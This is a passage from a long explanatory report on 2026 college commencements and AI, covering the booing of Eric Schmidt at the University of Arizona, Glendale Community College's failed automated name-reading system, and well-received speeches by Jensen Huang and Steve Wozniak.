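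Her complaint could also be used to argue for inviting Duffey, since she needed to know what collaborating with AI means in digital media and few people were better placed to explain it than an Adobe executive. But she needed to know before she started applying for jobs, and a commencement address to nearly two thousand people, most of them in other fields, was a poor place to learn it. The Marquette Wire had made much the same point before the ceremony, arguing that if ethical use of AI at work was so important, the university should have taught it throughout the degree instead of saving it for the last day. Wargo called the reminder of this uncertainty another "little dent in what was supposed to be a celebratory day".

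Marquette has since planned the kind of discussion that Brockway asked for, though it begins after the class of 2026 has left. Marquette University's *AI Events and Training* (2026) announces a year-long series for 2026–27 called "What Are We Building?", a "communal discernment exercise" about AI. The university links the series to an encyclical by Pope Leo and does not mention the protests.

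## University of Arizona: Eric Schmidt, May 15

Eric Schmidt faced a far larger and more varied crowd than Caulfield, Borchetta or Duffey did. The University of Arizona, in Tucson, holds one evening ceremony for all its colleges in its football stadium, where its president, Suresh Garimella, was due to confer about 10,000 degrees, from bachelor's to doctorates. The university says more than 30,000 guests come each year, so families and friends probably far outnumbered the graduates.

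The ceremony began at 7:30 p.m. on Friday, May 15, a week after Caulfield's speech in Florida. Two early reports, SiliconANGLE's *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026) and MacLeod's *The Kids Are All Right* (2026), wrongly put the speech on Sunday. The university published its own account, *Thousands celebrate the newest graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement* (2026), that Friday.

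### Why Arizona invited him

Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, then chaired the company and later its parent, Alphabet, until 2018. When the University of Arizona (2026) announced him as its speaker on April 20, it called him a "leading architect in the era of Artificial Intelligence". By then he worked on AI mostly as an adviser, advocate and investor. In 2021 he started the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in AI, and he regularly testifies before Congress. He also wrote a book about AI with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Craig Mundie. The Daily Wildcat, Arizona's student newspaper, pointed readers to his 2025 TED talk, "The AI Revolution is Underhyped", in which he argued that AI would eventually reach every part of life and that people could no longer ignore it.

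The university also had its own reason to honor him. Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, founded Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization that is developing Lazuli, which would be the first space telescope paid for entirely with private money. The university is designing instruments for the telescope, which is to have a main mirror three meters across. The Daily Wildcat reports that Lazuli is planned for completion in 2029 and that Schmidt Sciences is helping to fund the university's work on adaptive optics, a technique that uses deformable mirrors to sharpen images. The university's astronomers hope to see planets too dim for current telescopes. Ewan Douglas, an astronomer at its Steward Observatory, told the paper that he wanted to shorten the wait for pictures of "planets like our own around nearby stars".

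Garimella emphasized the telescope in his letter to the campus, the University of Arizona's *Announcing our 2026 Commencement Speaker* (2026), and wrote that he could "think of no one better" to send off the class. The College of Science would give Schmidt an honorary doctorate. Four other people were to receive honorary degrees that evening, including the former congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords and Alice Chaiten Baker, a longtime donor to the university.

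Schmidt was a fairly ordinary choice for a research university, and the telescope gave him a closer connection to Arizona than many celebrity speakers have to their hosts. It also meant that Garimella was honoring someone whose money the university's astronomers were relying on. Garimella had the final say over honorary degrees under the procedure that the Faculty Senate had voted against in February, so students who objected to Schmidt knew that Garimella was responsible.

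### The campaign against Schmidt

The organized protest began over Schmidt's personal conduct. On April 28, eight days after the announcement, the Women and Gender Student Council sent out a petition, according to the Arizona Daily Star. *Immediate Removal of Eric Schmidt as the UA 2026 Commencement Speaker* (2026) asked Garimella and other administrators to drop Schmidt as speaker, withhold his degree and cut the university's financial ties with Schmidt Sciences. Its grounds were a lawsuit against him by Michelle Ritter, his former girlfriend and business partner, and the appearance of his name in the Epstein files.

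Ritter sued Schmidt in November 2025, alleging that he raped her in 2021 on a yacht near Mexico and had sex with her without her consent in 2023 at Burning Man, a festival in Nevada. She also alleged that he and a team of engineers had built a "backdoor" into Google's servers that let him spy on her. Schmidt denies the allegations. His attorney, Patricia Glaser, called Ritter's claims "false and defamatory", said that Ritter's "own words" contradicted them, and described the lawsuit as an attempt to escape an existing arbitration over a business dispute.

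In March 2026 a Los Angeles judge, Michael Small, sent the case to arbitration, where a private arbitrator would hear it instead of a judge and jury in open court. Ritter had argued that a 2022 federal law entitled her to a public hearing. Small ruled that the law applied only to arbitration agreements made before the alleged wrongdoing. Ritter and Schmidt had signed their settlement and arbitration agreement in December 2024, after the events she described. The ruling did not decide whether her account was true, but the petition's organizers treated it as established and called Schmidt an "abuser."

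The organizers' second ground was weaker. They wrote that the Epstein files, about 3.5 million pages of records relating to the late financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, named Schmidt as a frequent invitee to Epstein's private island. The Star and The Daily Wildcat summarized national news reports that instead describe emails and invitations to dinners and parties, with little or no direct contact between the two men. Schmidt reportedly declined a dinner at Epstein's house in 2013, and Epstein wrote that year that he had not seen him in "quite a while". The Daily Wildcat reported that it was unclear how many of the other events Schmidt attended. Hollingsworth and Gecker noted that being named in the files is not evidence of wrongdoing.

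The organizers also seem to have misunderstood the telescope partnership. They asked the university to stop funding Schmidt Sciences, but The Daily Wildcat described Schmidt Sciences as funding the university's scientists.

The petition had 850 signatures on May 6 and more than 1,260 on May 13, two days before the ceremony. It eventually reached at least 1,404. Staff, faculty and local residents could also sign, so the totals don't measure how many graduates objected to Schmidt, but they show that the dispute was well known on campus. Student groups held a press conference on May 4, and another campus group, the Coalition to Protect Students and Workers, emailed every faculty department.

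The petition did not mention jobs or AI's effects on them, but AI did come up in the wider campaign. Audrey Zelinka, a member of Students for Socialism who was about to receive a master's degree in public health, told the Star that her group already disagreed with Google's AI policies and its work for the American military when it heard that Schmidt was coming. Students and faculty then looked further into him and found the lawsuit and the Epstein references.

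Mitch Zak, a university spokesman, responded to the protest by praising Schmidt's "extraordinary leadership and global contributions in technology, innovation and scientific advancement" and citing his partnerships with the university. Zak did not say whether officials had considered Ritter's lawsuit when they chose Schmidt. Schmidt's spokespeople declined to comment to the Star. Francisco Burke, an undergraduate who worked at the campus Women and Gender Resource Center, complained that administrators had been "radio silent" and were hoping the problem would go away.

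Just before the ceremony, the Arizona Daily Star reported that several groups planned to hand out flyers describing Ritter's allegations. They asked people to "turn their backs to the stage" when Schmidt came on, boo, or do both. Burke said there would be thousands of survivors of gender-based violence in the crowd, and that people "should just know who the university has decided to have speak".

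### The speech and the boos

The university posted the text of Schmidt's speech, without marking the boos, on the same web page as Garimella's *President's 2026 Commencement Welcome* (2026). PC Gamer's *'I understand that fear'* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the booing. It describes the video almost line by line and reports that people started booing Schmidt before he reached the lectern.

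Schmidt opened by recalling 1982, the year he finished his doctorate and Time magazine named the personal computer its Person of the Year. He said he and his colleagues had believed that connecting everyone on Earth would make people wiser and kinder, and that they were "adding stones to a cathedral of knowledge". PC Gamer reported that the crowd began to rumble. Schmidt then said that the tools that connected people had also isolated them, and that online platforms had rewarded outrage and "degraded the public square". He said nobody had planned to build something that would polarize democracies and unsettle a generation of young people, "but it happened".

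Schmidt had not yet mentioned AI when he said that the platforms gave everyone a voice and added "like you're using now". He was presumably talking to people who were shouting at him.

When he did, the noise rose sharply. He told the graduates that Time had chosen "the architects of artificial intelligence" as its Person of the Year for 2025, and a large part of the crowd jeered. He then said that this transformation would be larger and faster than the last, and would touch "every profession, every classroom, every hospital" and every relationship the graduates had. Hollingsworth and Gecker report that the booing grew as he said this. "I know what many of you are feeling about that," Schmidt said. "I can hear you."

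Schmidt began to say "There is a fear" and had to pause because of the boos. He then listed what he thought the graduates feared: that machines were coming, jobs were evaporating, the climate was breaking, politics was fractured, and they were inheriting a mess they had not made. He smiled, held up his hands and called the fear rational. He also said that social media algorithms amplified it every day because fear earns clicks.

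Schmidt answered this fear by saying that people who talk about the future as already decided surrender their "agency". He told the graduates that they would help build the future, and that the open question was whether they would "help shape artificial intelligence". PC Gamer reports louder boos and more nervous smiling at that point. Schmidt asked the graduates to bring human values, including open debate, equality and respect for those they disagreed with, to decisions about AI. He also praised immigrants and said that America was at its best when ambitious people wanted to come.

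Schmidt then said AI was already designing molecules and finding patterns in genetic data, and would lead to new antibiotics and cancer treatments. He spoke proudly of the university's telescope work. "If you don't care about science, that's okay," he said, because AI was going to "touch everything else as well". PC Gamer called the boos that followed the biggest of the evening.

The university's text gives that line more gently, as "if science is not your passion". Gizmodo also quoted him as saying "If you don't care about science", so for this line the university seems to have posted his planned wording. His actual words could easily have sounded dismissive to music or history graduates, who were hearing that AI would reach their fields whether they cared about it or not.

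Schmidt said, for example, that a graduate with an idea for a company could build a website overnight. Anyone could have a personal tutor in any language, and someone who wanted to solve a problem could assemble "a team of AI agents" to do the parts they couldn't do alone. He said anyone offered "a seat on the rocket ship" should "just get on" without asking which seat it was.

SiliconANGLE reported that the mood turned only when Schmidt began discussing AI agents, but the other accounts place the change earlier. Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech* reported that the boos intensified after he compared AI with earlier technologies, which fits PC Gamer's account of the Time magazine line. Tom's Hardware also reported that his comments on AI drew some of the loudest hostility, and quoted the passage on agents and the rocket ship. The boos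 clearly grew louder several times, and some reporters may have mistaken a later increase for the start.

The last third of the speech was conventional. Schmidt advised the graduates to say yes to opportunities, build a team, "fail quickly" and bet on themselves. He promised they would remember their friends and mentors more fondly than their salaries. He said AI models would keep getting more powerful, but people would still supply the judgment and conscience to decide what was worth building. He singled out Carlo Scarpa, a graduating computer science student whose father had missed Schmidt's commencement speech in 2004 because Carlo was being born. "The future is not yet finished," he concluded. "It is now your turn to shape it."

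### Shaping something inevitable

Schmidt's argument was more careful than the clips of the booing might suggest. He began by admitting that his generation of engineers had done harm without meaning to, which Caulfield and Borchetta never did. He took the graduates' fears seriously enough to list them, and he did not tell anyone to "deal with it". PC Gamer accused him of dismissing the fears as social media brainwashing. That seems unfair, since he had just called them rational, and a reasonable fear can still be made worse by what people see online every day.

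Schmidt's main argument was that AI was certain to spread, but that people could still decide what it would do. These claims are compatible. Americans in the 1920s had little chance of getting rid of the car, but people later won seat belts, speed limits and driving tests. His warning about despair follows from this, because if graduates who worry about AI conclude that they can't affect it, they leave the decisions to people who worry less.

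But the way he separated the two questions left the graduates little to decide. Many people want a say in whether AI is used in a particular place. A teacher may want it kept out of an essay class, or a patient may want to talk only to a human therapist. Schmidt said that it would enter every classroom and every relationship. Someone who accepts that forecast can still argue about which AI a school buys, but can no longer argue for keeping it out. MacLeod complained that Schmidt had told young people facing "a brutal job market" to get on board with AI, and Gizmodo wrote that he could have sounded arrogant to a crowd that had heard "a million times" that AI was inevitable.

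Schmidt advised graduates to board the rocket ship without asking where they would sit. That may be good career advice for somebody with an offer from a fast-growing company. But passengers don't steer a rocket, so the advice is hard to reconcile with his request, a few minutes earlier, that graduates use their judgment about what AI should be for. Near the end he also said that "the builders will always outrun the bystanders", which doesn't account for people who have thought carefully about AI and decided to oppose some uses of it.

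The people who built the internet were in the room where decisions were made and, by Schmidt's account, had excellent intentions, but they still helped to produce isolation and outrage. Schmidt did call for the next group of builders to include a wider range of people and have clearer values, but he did not explain what would make things go better this time. If the pressure to attract clicks defeated his generation's good intentions, a graduate who joins an AI company will need more than good intentions to resist similar pressures.

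Schmidt mentioned legislatures once, in a list of places where people build the future, and otherwise talked mostly about making things. Nevada's secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, who received an alumni award at the same ceremony, was more specific about political power. He urged the graduates to register and vote, and told them that young voters could "change the direction of this country". A graduate with no hope of a job in AI could act on that advice. Schmidt might well have agreed with it, and his invitation would have had more substance if he had spent a few sentences on what voters, workers or professional bodies could demand of AI companies.

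### How much of the booing was about AI

The booing began before Schmidt reached the lectern, so the first boos weren't a response to his speech. The campaign over Ritter's allegations and the Epstein files probably prompted many of them, because student groups had asked people to boo him. PC Gamer also cites a Business Insider report that some people had planned to boo over the allegations. Others may have objected to Schmidt as a representative of Google or of AI, as Zelinka did before she knew about the lawsuit.

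Olivia Malone, a 22-year-old graduate bound for law school, told Hollingsworth and Gecker that people near her were yelling "Epstein files! Epstein files!" Her own complaint was mainly about AI. She called the speech "incredibly disrespectful" because students were "discouraged from using it and penalized for using it", and then had to listen to a champion of AI. Sami Wargo made a similar complaint about Marquette. It would apply to any speaker who told graduates to assemble a team of AI agents, because using that kind of help could have got Malone into trouble a month earlier.

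Malone also said that the speech "felt like the longest Gemini ad ever", referring to Google's AI chatbot. The posted text doesn't mention Gemini or Google, but Schmidt's main scientific example, predicting how proteins fold, was the work of Google DeepMind, and he described AI's benefits as confidently as a company describes its product. Malone's objection concerns both AI and Schmidt, and can't sensibly be assigned to just one of them.

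The timing of the boos points more strongly to AI as the cause. The allegations against Schmidt were the same throughout the speech, but the crowd got louder when he mentioned the architects of AI and loudest when he said that AI would touch everything else. If the crowd had been protesting only about Ritter and Epstein, it would have had little reason to react so closely to his subject. Caulfield's praise of AI had also drawn loud boos the week before, without any scandal about the speaker.

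That evidence is limited because people who came to boo Schmidt still had to choose when to do it, and by May 15 the Florida clip had shown people across the country that a line about AI was a good time. Hostility toward him may also have made people with milder doubts about AI more willing to join in. The response to Garimella's welcome is ambiguous for the same reason. He called AI "a useful tool" that was increasingly part of daily life, but added that it raised questions about "what's real and what isn't". None of the news reports mentions boos for him. That may be because he spoke briefly and included a drawback, or because much of the crowd was saving its anger for Schmidt.

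Technology executives can also attract protests that have little to do with their speeches. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sidestepped AI in his June speech at Stanford, but some graduates walked out over the company's Project Nimbus contract, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Google's Sundar Pichai chose optimism over AI at Stanford*.

Opposition to Schmidt probably started the booing, and AI probably made it much bigger. We can't tell from a video how many people booed for each reason, especially in a stadium where guests could boo as loudly as graduates. Some of the coverage wrongly treated the booing as simply a rejection of AI. MacLeod's opening, for instance, presents it as graduates booing another "pro-AI speaker". But the allegations don't explain why the loudest boos came during a sentence about AI and work.

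### What Schmidt has said since

The university's report of the ceremony did not mention the boos, though thousands of people had watched Schmidt struggle to be heard. It summarized his message at length and accurately reported that he thought it made sense for graduates to be skeptical or even fearful of a world driven by AI. Fox Business repeated Zak's defense of the invitation after the speech, but he had given that defense beforehand.

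Schmidt discussed AI and work again in October with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, as reported in Fortune in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026). Schmidt recalled spending 12 hours a day in meetings at Google and said that AI could now remove much of this "coordination tax". He said a friend had just laid off 20 percent of his workforce, including the "glue people" who planned, coordinated and passed information around. Schmidt expected more such layoffs. He said a company with 10,000 employees probably had "a couple of thousand people who you don't need", and its managers should find a legal and humane way to move them out.

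Schmidt told Tangen that companies would still need great inventors, salespeople and leaders, as well as people to deal with governments. Few new graduates are any of these yet. Many start in office jobs that involve a lot of scheduling, note-taking and chasing people for information, which resembles the work Schmidt expects to disappear.

In May, Schmidt had presented "the jobs are evaporating" as a fear he understood, then assured the graduates that AI was not taking the future from them. Five months later he gave an investor a rough estimate of how many jobs a big company could do without. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since he never promised the graduates that large companies would keep all their staff, and an economy can lose coordinators while gaining jobs elsewhere. But the estimate would have given the graduates a clearer idea of what he expected.

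Fore also reported that Schmidt owns about 1 percent of the AI company Anthropic. The stake would be worth around $20 billion if the company went public at its target value of $2 trillion. Schmidt did not mention it when he told the graduates to get on the rocket ship. His stake gives some support to Malone's suspicion that the speech was self-serving, although she had the wrong AI company in mind. His forecasts could still be right, and he may have invested because he believed them.

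## Glendale Community College: an AI system that missed graduates' names

On the afternoon of Friday, May 15, a few hours before Schmidt spoke in Tucson, the crowd at Glendale Community College's graduation also booed AI, though nobody on stage had been praising it. The college, just outside Phoenix, was using an AI system to announce its graduates, and the system announced the wrong names or none at all.

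### The ceremony

Graduates carried cards to the stage and scanned them to trigger their names. Soon after the first graduates, the names over the loudspeakers and on the big screen stopped matching the people collecting their diplomas, Grace Reimer told the Arizona Republic, whose report also ran in the Arizona Daily Star (2026). Then the names on the screen froze, according to AZFamily's *AI system fails during Glendale Community College graduation ceremony* (2026). KYMA's *AI system fails during college graduation in Arizona* adds that a screen to the left of the stage went blank.

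Reimer, who was receiving an associate's degree in fine arts, realized that something was wrong only after she returned to her seat. She hadn't heard much cheering, even though her family is loud. Several minutes later she heard her name. In photographs she is holding her degree while the screen shows a different name and degree. Mariah Chavez, 30, had finished an early childhood program while caring for a newborn, and wanted her five-year-old son to see her graduate. He couldn't pick her out until she was walking back to her seat. The system never called the name of Aidan Benjamin's cousin.

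The ceremony stopped nearly an hour in, and the college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, came to the podium six minutes later, according to Phoenix New Times. "We're using a new AI system as our reader," she said with a smile. The crowd booed, and she called it "a lesson learned for us". She said graduates who had missed their names could not walk again because they had already handed over their cards. She said she hoped that crossing the stage and getting a picture had been the most meaningful part. The boos continued. A few minutes later she changed her mind and invited anyone who wanted to hear their name to walk again. This time, as some families were leaving, the graduates gave their names to a person, who read them out.

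The Republic reported that the system mixed up or skipped hundreds of names, but Phoenix New Times put the number of affected graduates at about one hundred. The college has not published a figure.

AI was only part of what the crowd was booing. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in 2024, graduates of Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia booed a human reader who mangled names for about half an hour before the university found a replacement. The reader pronounced "Thomas" as "Too-Moo-May". At Glendale, Hernandez was also refusing to let people walk a second time. Reimer was hurt that college leaders "stood up there and laughed about it". One of them, vice president Lorelei Konopka, joked that her own part of the ceremony "doesn't require AI".

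Still, AI was an especially bad excuse to give these students. Reimer said they could fail a course, or be suspended or expelled, if the college caught them using it. The Maricopa County Community College District, which oversees Glendale, told Phoenix New Times that professors set their own rules on AI use. Malone made a similar complaint about Schmidt's speech that evening, but the Glendale students had just watched their college use AI badly.

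Hernandez later apologized to the graduates in a letter. Reimer ran it through a couple of AI detectors, which labeled it as AI writing, and she found that "hilarious" but also insincere. The district's spokesperson, Lindsey Wilson, denied that AI had written it. Detectors can mistake human prose for AI output, so Reimer's test doesn't settle whether AI wrote the letter. Wilson also apologized on the district's behalf and said that the college had corrected the problem during the ceremony, though some people had already gone home by then.

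### How automated name reading works

The district declined to name the company behind Glendale's system. Tassel, a graduation company formerly called MarchingOrder, offers the best-documented service of this kind. It introduced its AI voices in fall 2024 and prepares most of the names weeks before the ceremony.

In KJZZ's *He's been an ASU graduation reader for decades* (2026), Peter Lafford, who has announced graduates at Arizona State University for three decades, described how the system's AI voices were made. He and other readers recorded about an hour of names, which Tassel and the voice company ElevenLabs used to build AI copies of their voices. Tassel also uses a database of pronunciations for more than 100,000 names.

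Graduates then register online, where they can spell their names phonetically and listen to the AI's pronunciation. They can ask for changes up to three times. If they still dislike the result, a voice artist records the name, using the graduate's own recording as a guide. Lafford (2025), in *ASU Graduations are now optimized with AI voices*, reported that graduates approved about 80 percent of the AI versions of 21,000 names at Arizona State that spring. He and three colleagues recorded the other 4,500 or so themselves. Without the approval step, about one graduate in five would have heard a version they didn't want.

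Some graduates never check, and the University of South Carolina tells them it will still have their names recorded in advance, "based on professional judgement".

Each graduate receives a QR code, on a phone or a printed card, that identifies the recording of their name. At Hofstra University in New York, staff store the approved recordings on a laptop. When someone scans the code, the laptop plays the recording and the name appears on the screen. The university told The Hofstra Chronicle that it uses no real-time AI to announce names. A graduate of Clark University in Massachusetts recalled in The Scarlet's *Hey Clark, Say Our Names* that the dean scanned the card and whispered, "Don't start walking until you hear your name."

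That instruction matters because the system recognizes a code, not a face. If a scan fails or a recording plays late and the line keeps moving, the next person may cross the stage to somebody else's name, and the delay can carry over to everyone behind them. Human readers usually avoid this problem. At the University of South Florida, graduates sit where they like, so the reader doesn't know their order in advance, but each graduate hands over a card on reaching the stage. The reader may mispronounce the name on the card, but it will be the right name.

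USC Rossier's *STAGE PASS (on Tassel.com)*, which gives instructions to education graduates at the University of Southern California, warns that dim or cracked phone screens, creased printouts and slow wifi can interfere with scanning. The sound can also fail when the scan works. At one ceremony after the pandemic, Lafford scanned two cards and saw the names appear on the screen, but heard nothing. He read the rest live from behind a mask, and the event's coordinator didn't notice. He told KJZZ that Tassel recommends keeping a second computer ready beside the first, and having someone at the stage who can read the card if both fail. The setup page for a rival product, StageClip's *CenterStage Library*, also calls for two laptops and two scanners.

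### What probably went wrong at Glendale

The college has not explained the cause beyond "a technical issue". Wilson said in May that the college was reviewing what had happened and how it would run future ceremonies, but no findings have become public.

Lafford was more definite, telling KJZZ, "That wasn't an AI problem, that was an AV problem," meaning a fault in the audio-visual equipment. He suggested the computer, the audio connection or the scanners as possible causes, and thought the names in the video sounded fine. He had no inside knowledge of the failure, and his AI voice is part of Tassel's service, so he had some reason to defend the technology. KJZZ disclosed that the college district holds the station's broadcasting license.

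The evidence mostly supports him, though. The system did play Reimer's name, but several minutes late. A poor synthetic voice would not cause that delay or freeze a screen. PC Gamer's *An AI speaker messed up and skipped the names of students* attributed the skipped names to "an apparent timing error". It also reported mispronunciations, but the graduates quoted by local news outlets complained of wrong, late and missing names.

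If Lafford is right, the same thing could have happened without AI. University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The perfect idea to ensure perfect name pronunciations at commencement* (2023) describes a system, introduced in December 2023, in which graduates scanned a QR code to play recordings they had made themselves. A broken scanner would have stopped those recordings from playing too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nevertheless lists the Glendale failure in its database of AI incidents. The database's AI-generated summary, OECD's *AI Name-Reading System Malfunctions at Arizona Graduation Ceremony* (2026), attributes the failure to "unproven AI technology", which goes further than the public evidence.

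None of this excuses the college. Whatever failed, nobody was ready to take over quickly, and Hernandez at first treated the missing cards as a reason not to try. She also blamed AI from the podium before anyone had investigated, which helps explain why the crowd and most reporters did the same.

### Why colleges buy these systems

Automated name reading was no longer unusual by 2026. Tassel's chief executive, Chase Rigby, wrote that the company had generated 1.3 million names in 2025 and would generate almost 2 million in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Tassel had hundreds of schools as clients. Most were colleges, though high schools were starting to follow, according to *A New Use for AI* in Education Week (Blad, 2026).

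The main selling point is pronunciation. Lafford used to read names that graduates had scribbled on index cards and held in their "sweaty little palm" for half an hour. Few readers can guess every name correctly from such cards, and they are most likely to mispronounce names they don't know. Blad notes that students of color made up 54 percent of American public high school graduates in 2023–24, up from 34 percent twenty years earlier. Volunteers who will get every name right have also become harder to find.

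Speed and cost matter too. Lafford wrote that a ceremony with graduates coming from both sides of the stage can get through more than 1,200 names in an hour, which people appreciate in a hot Arizona stadium. The high school system in Alexandria, Virginia, paid $4,000. In *AI Is Now Announcing Student Names At Graduation, People Are Not Happy*, Barrientos called that a bargain compared with renting an arena for longer. Tassel charges more for recordings made entirely by people. But faculty volunteers are free, so a college saves money with AI only if it would otherwise have paid professionals or gone over its time.

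### How other ceremonies went

Most reports from elsewhere describe systems that worked but that students still disliked. One school, West Chester University in Pennsylvania, used AI in December 2024 without realizing it. After years of complaints about mispronounced names, administrators had chosen a voice actor from Tassel's samples. Tassel later started cloning its actors' voices and sent notice of the change to an employee who no longer handled commencement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *West Chester University used AI in its graduation ceremony without knowing it* (2025).

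The provost, Jeffery Osgood, thought the ceremony was a great success and "did not see one disappointed face". Rigby told Axios (*West Chester University used AI at graduation*, 2025) that graduates had approved 84 percent of the AI recordings and voice artists had recorded the rest. But when students learned about the AI, more than 1,000 people signed a petition against it. The university first denied having used AI, then admitted it, and eventually paid for human recordings. Nobody seems to have noticed the voice at the time, so the petitioners must have objected mainly to the lack of human effort rather than to how the voice sounded.

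Northeastern University in Boston drew the same objection in 2025. Henry Bova, a journalism graduate, told Boston.com that the AI announcements felt "alien and weird" (*Northeastern used AI to announce graduates' names. Some say they deserved better*, 2025). Sophia Seremetis, a design graduate, accepted that the ceremony had moved quickly but said a human reader could have learned the names and kept to time. She would have asked for a human recording if she had known she could. Northeastern described its feedback as "overwhelmingly positive" and did not elaborate.

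The technology also got some names wrong. An Instagram commenter quoted in Futurism's *Wrath of the Grads* had followed the instructions for spelling a name phonetically but still heard it mispronounced, an error now "forever documented in videos". Students at Pace University in New York compared their 2025 ceremony to a supermarket self-checkout, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Ruins Multiple Graduation Ceremonies* (2026).

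Schools responded differently to protests against AI name readers. Columbia used them for a second year in 2026 despite objections from students. In Utah, Northridge High School went back to having teachers read the names after a petition drew more than 1,000 signatures. Nearby Davis High School kept Tassel despite a petition almost as large, but arranged for students to read the names live if the system failed. Eva Cowan, who started the Northridge petition, said in KSL's *Davis County students petition 3 schools over use of AI* (2026) that teachers had always told students not to use AI, but "when it helps the people who are in charge, it's OK". She also said that typing names phonetically had been a problem for Hispanic students, whom the system should have helped. In Alexandria, an administrator reported "rave reviews" and no misspoken names, and the city planned to use Tassel again in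 June 2026, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria City High School graduation next month to use AI name-reading* (2026). In October, students at Oakland University in Michigan objected to similar plans, according to Shaykhet's *AI reading of graduate names at Oakland University commencement draws pushback* (2026).

Rigby told Blad, "I don't know a more human application of AI than this." He has a point about large ceremonies, where the person reading names often doesn't know the graduates and a family that has traveled far may care most about hearing the right name. June Prakash, a parent and teachers' union president in Arlington, Virginia, argued that handing the job to AI could suggest that "efficiency matters more than identity".

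Her argument is strongest when a school has someone willing to learn the names. At Washington-Liberty High School in Arlington, the same staff member had read every graduate's name for twenty years, until several colleagues shared the job in 2025 and stumbled over some of them. The school planned to use Tassel for its 700 graduates in 2026 but dropped the plan after the complaints. The longtime reader agreed to come back and practice the names with students beforehand.

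## Speakers who were applauded for talking about AI, and one who left it out

On Sunday, May 10, two days after Caulfield spoke in Florida, Jensen Huang praised AI for most of a commencement speech in Pittsburgh, and the crowd applauded. Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and at the time the most valuable company in the world, so few people had more to gain from the spread of AI. The applause suggests that graduates in 2026 were not ready to boo everyone who praised the technology.

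### Jensen Huang at Carnegie Mellon

Huang spoke in the rain at Carnegie Mellon University's stadium. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) reported that it conferred more than 5,800 degrees that day and gave Huang an honorary doctorate. Before the ceremony, Huang met students who showed him their work in computer science and robotics. "AI started right here at Carnegie Mellon," he told the graduates. The university's researchers created the Logic Theorist, widely considered the first AI program, in the 1950s, and in 2018 it became the first American university to offer an undergraduate degree in AI. Not all of the graduates were engineers. The university also has a College of Fine Arts, and a Broadway producer received another of that day's honorary degrees.

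Huang's forecast was as sweeping as the one that Arizona's crowd jeered five days later. He said that his career had begun with the personal computer and the graduates' would begin with AI, which would be "bigger than anything before" and would change every industry. Like Schmidt, he argued that societies that retreat from technology "do not stop progress" and only lose the chance to shape it and benefit from it.

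Huang distinguished a job's tasks from its purpose. Radiologists read scans, but their purpose is to care for patients, so in his view AI could take over the reading and leave radiologists more valuable. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang tells Carnegie Mellon’s class of 2026 their career starts* (2026) objected that this holds in some clinics but not in others, where interpreting the scan is the bottleneck. If each radiologist can look after more patients, a hospital could also treat more people or hire fewer radiologists, and Huang gave no reason to expect the first.

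Jensen Huang told the graduates that "AI is not likely to replace you", but that somebody who used it better might. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Has a Surprising Message for Graduates* (Shibu, 2026) contrasted this with a 2025 warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Huang had said much the same to graduates in Taipei three years earlier (Shin, 2023, *Nvidia’s CEO just gave a graduation speech about the future of work*). His implied advice, to use AI better than other people do, is sensible for one person, but it can't work for a whole class, because graduates can't all be better with AI than the people they are competing against.

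Huang also said that everyone was "standing at the same starting line". He may have meant that a new technology makes experience count for less, which would help new graduates. But The Next Web described heavy demand for senior people in AI and a much tighter market for beginners.

In the most widely reported part of the speech, Huang told electricians, plumbers, ironworkers and builders that "this is your time", because America would have to build chip factories and data centers to support AI. Bove (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s message to electricians and plumbers*, found some support for this. The largest American technology companies could invest about $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. The staffing firm Randstad calculated from several million job postings that demand for skilled trades had grown 27 percent in three years, with growth of 30 percent for construction workers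 and 18 percent for electricians. But zoning, permits and power supply held up data center construction, which slowed in 2025 for the first time in five years, and other commercial building had been roughly flat since 2024. Electricians who wire a data center also have no guarantee of work after it is finished.

None of this was much use to Carnegie Mellon graduates, few of whom were about to enter the trades. Huang may have been thinking of a wider public. The Next Web noted that the trades had become more central to Nvidia's message that year as politicians worried more about AI and jobs.

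The evidence that the crowd liked Huang's speech is thin but consistent. *Your Career Starts at the Beginning of the AI Revolution* (Leib, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, reports that people cheered when he said scientists and engineers must "advance AI capabilities and AI safety together". Nvidia and the university both had reason to report cheers and leave out boos. *Commencement x AI, Carnegie Mellon edition* (techyes, 2026), a short item from an outlet with less at stake, reports "a few ovations" in a speech of nearly 20 minutes and contrasts him with Caulfield.

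No news report mentions boos or a protest, and there is no sign that the student newspaper, The Tartan, reported any dissent. Some grumbling may have gone unnoticed, but by late May reporters were looking for videos of booing at graduations and are unlikely to have ignored one of the head of Nvidia. The only line that Leib identifies as drawing cheers was about safety, so the applause doesn't show that the graduates accepted everything Huang told them about jobs. They did listen to a long speech in favor of AI without the booing that Caulfield faced after one sentence. Many of them could expect to work with Nvidia's chips or for companies that depend on them.

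### Steve Wozniak at Grand Valley State

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak got cheers for a joke about AI at Grand Valley State University in Michigan. Nautilus' *Finally a Commencement Speech That Gets AI Right* (2026) dates it to May 1, and PC Gamer's *Apple legend Steve Wozniak makes history again* (2026) dates it to May 2. Both could be right, because Wozniak spoke at all three of the university's ceremonies that weekend. Grand Valley State University's *GVSU Class of 2026 to be celebrated through three Commencement ceremonies* (2026) lists one on Friday evening, May 1, and two on Saturday, May 2, though it misprints the date of the last one as May 3. News reports also quote the joke in slightly different words, which suggests that he told it more than once.

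The three ceremonies had 3,263 graduates in total. Friday's graduates were mainly in computing, engineering and education, and Saturday morning's were mainly in business and the health professions. PC Gamer's version comes from Saturday afternoon, when Wozniak spoke to graduates in nursing and in the liberal arts and sciences. Some of that audience was much like Caulfield's.

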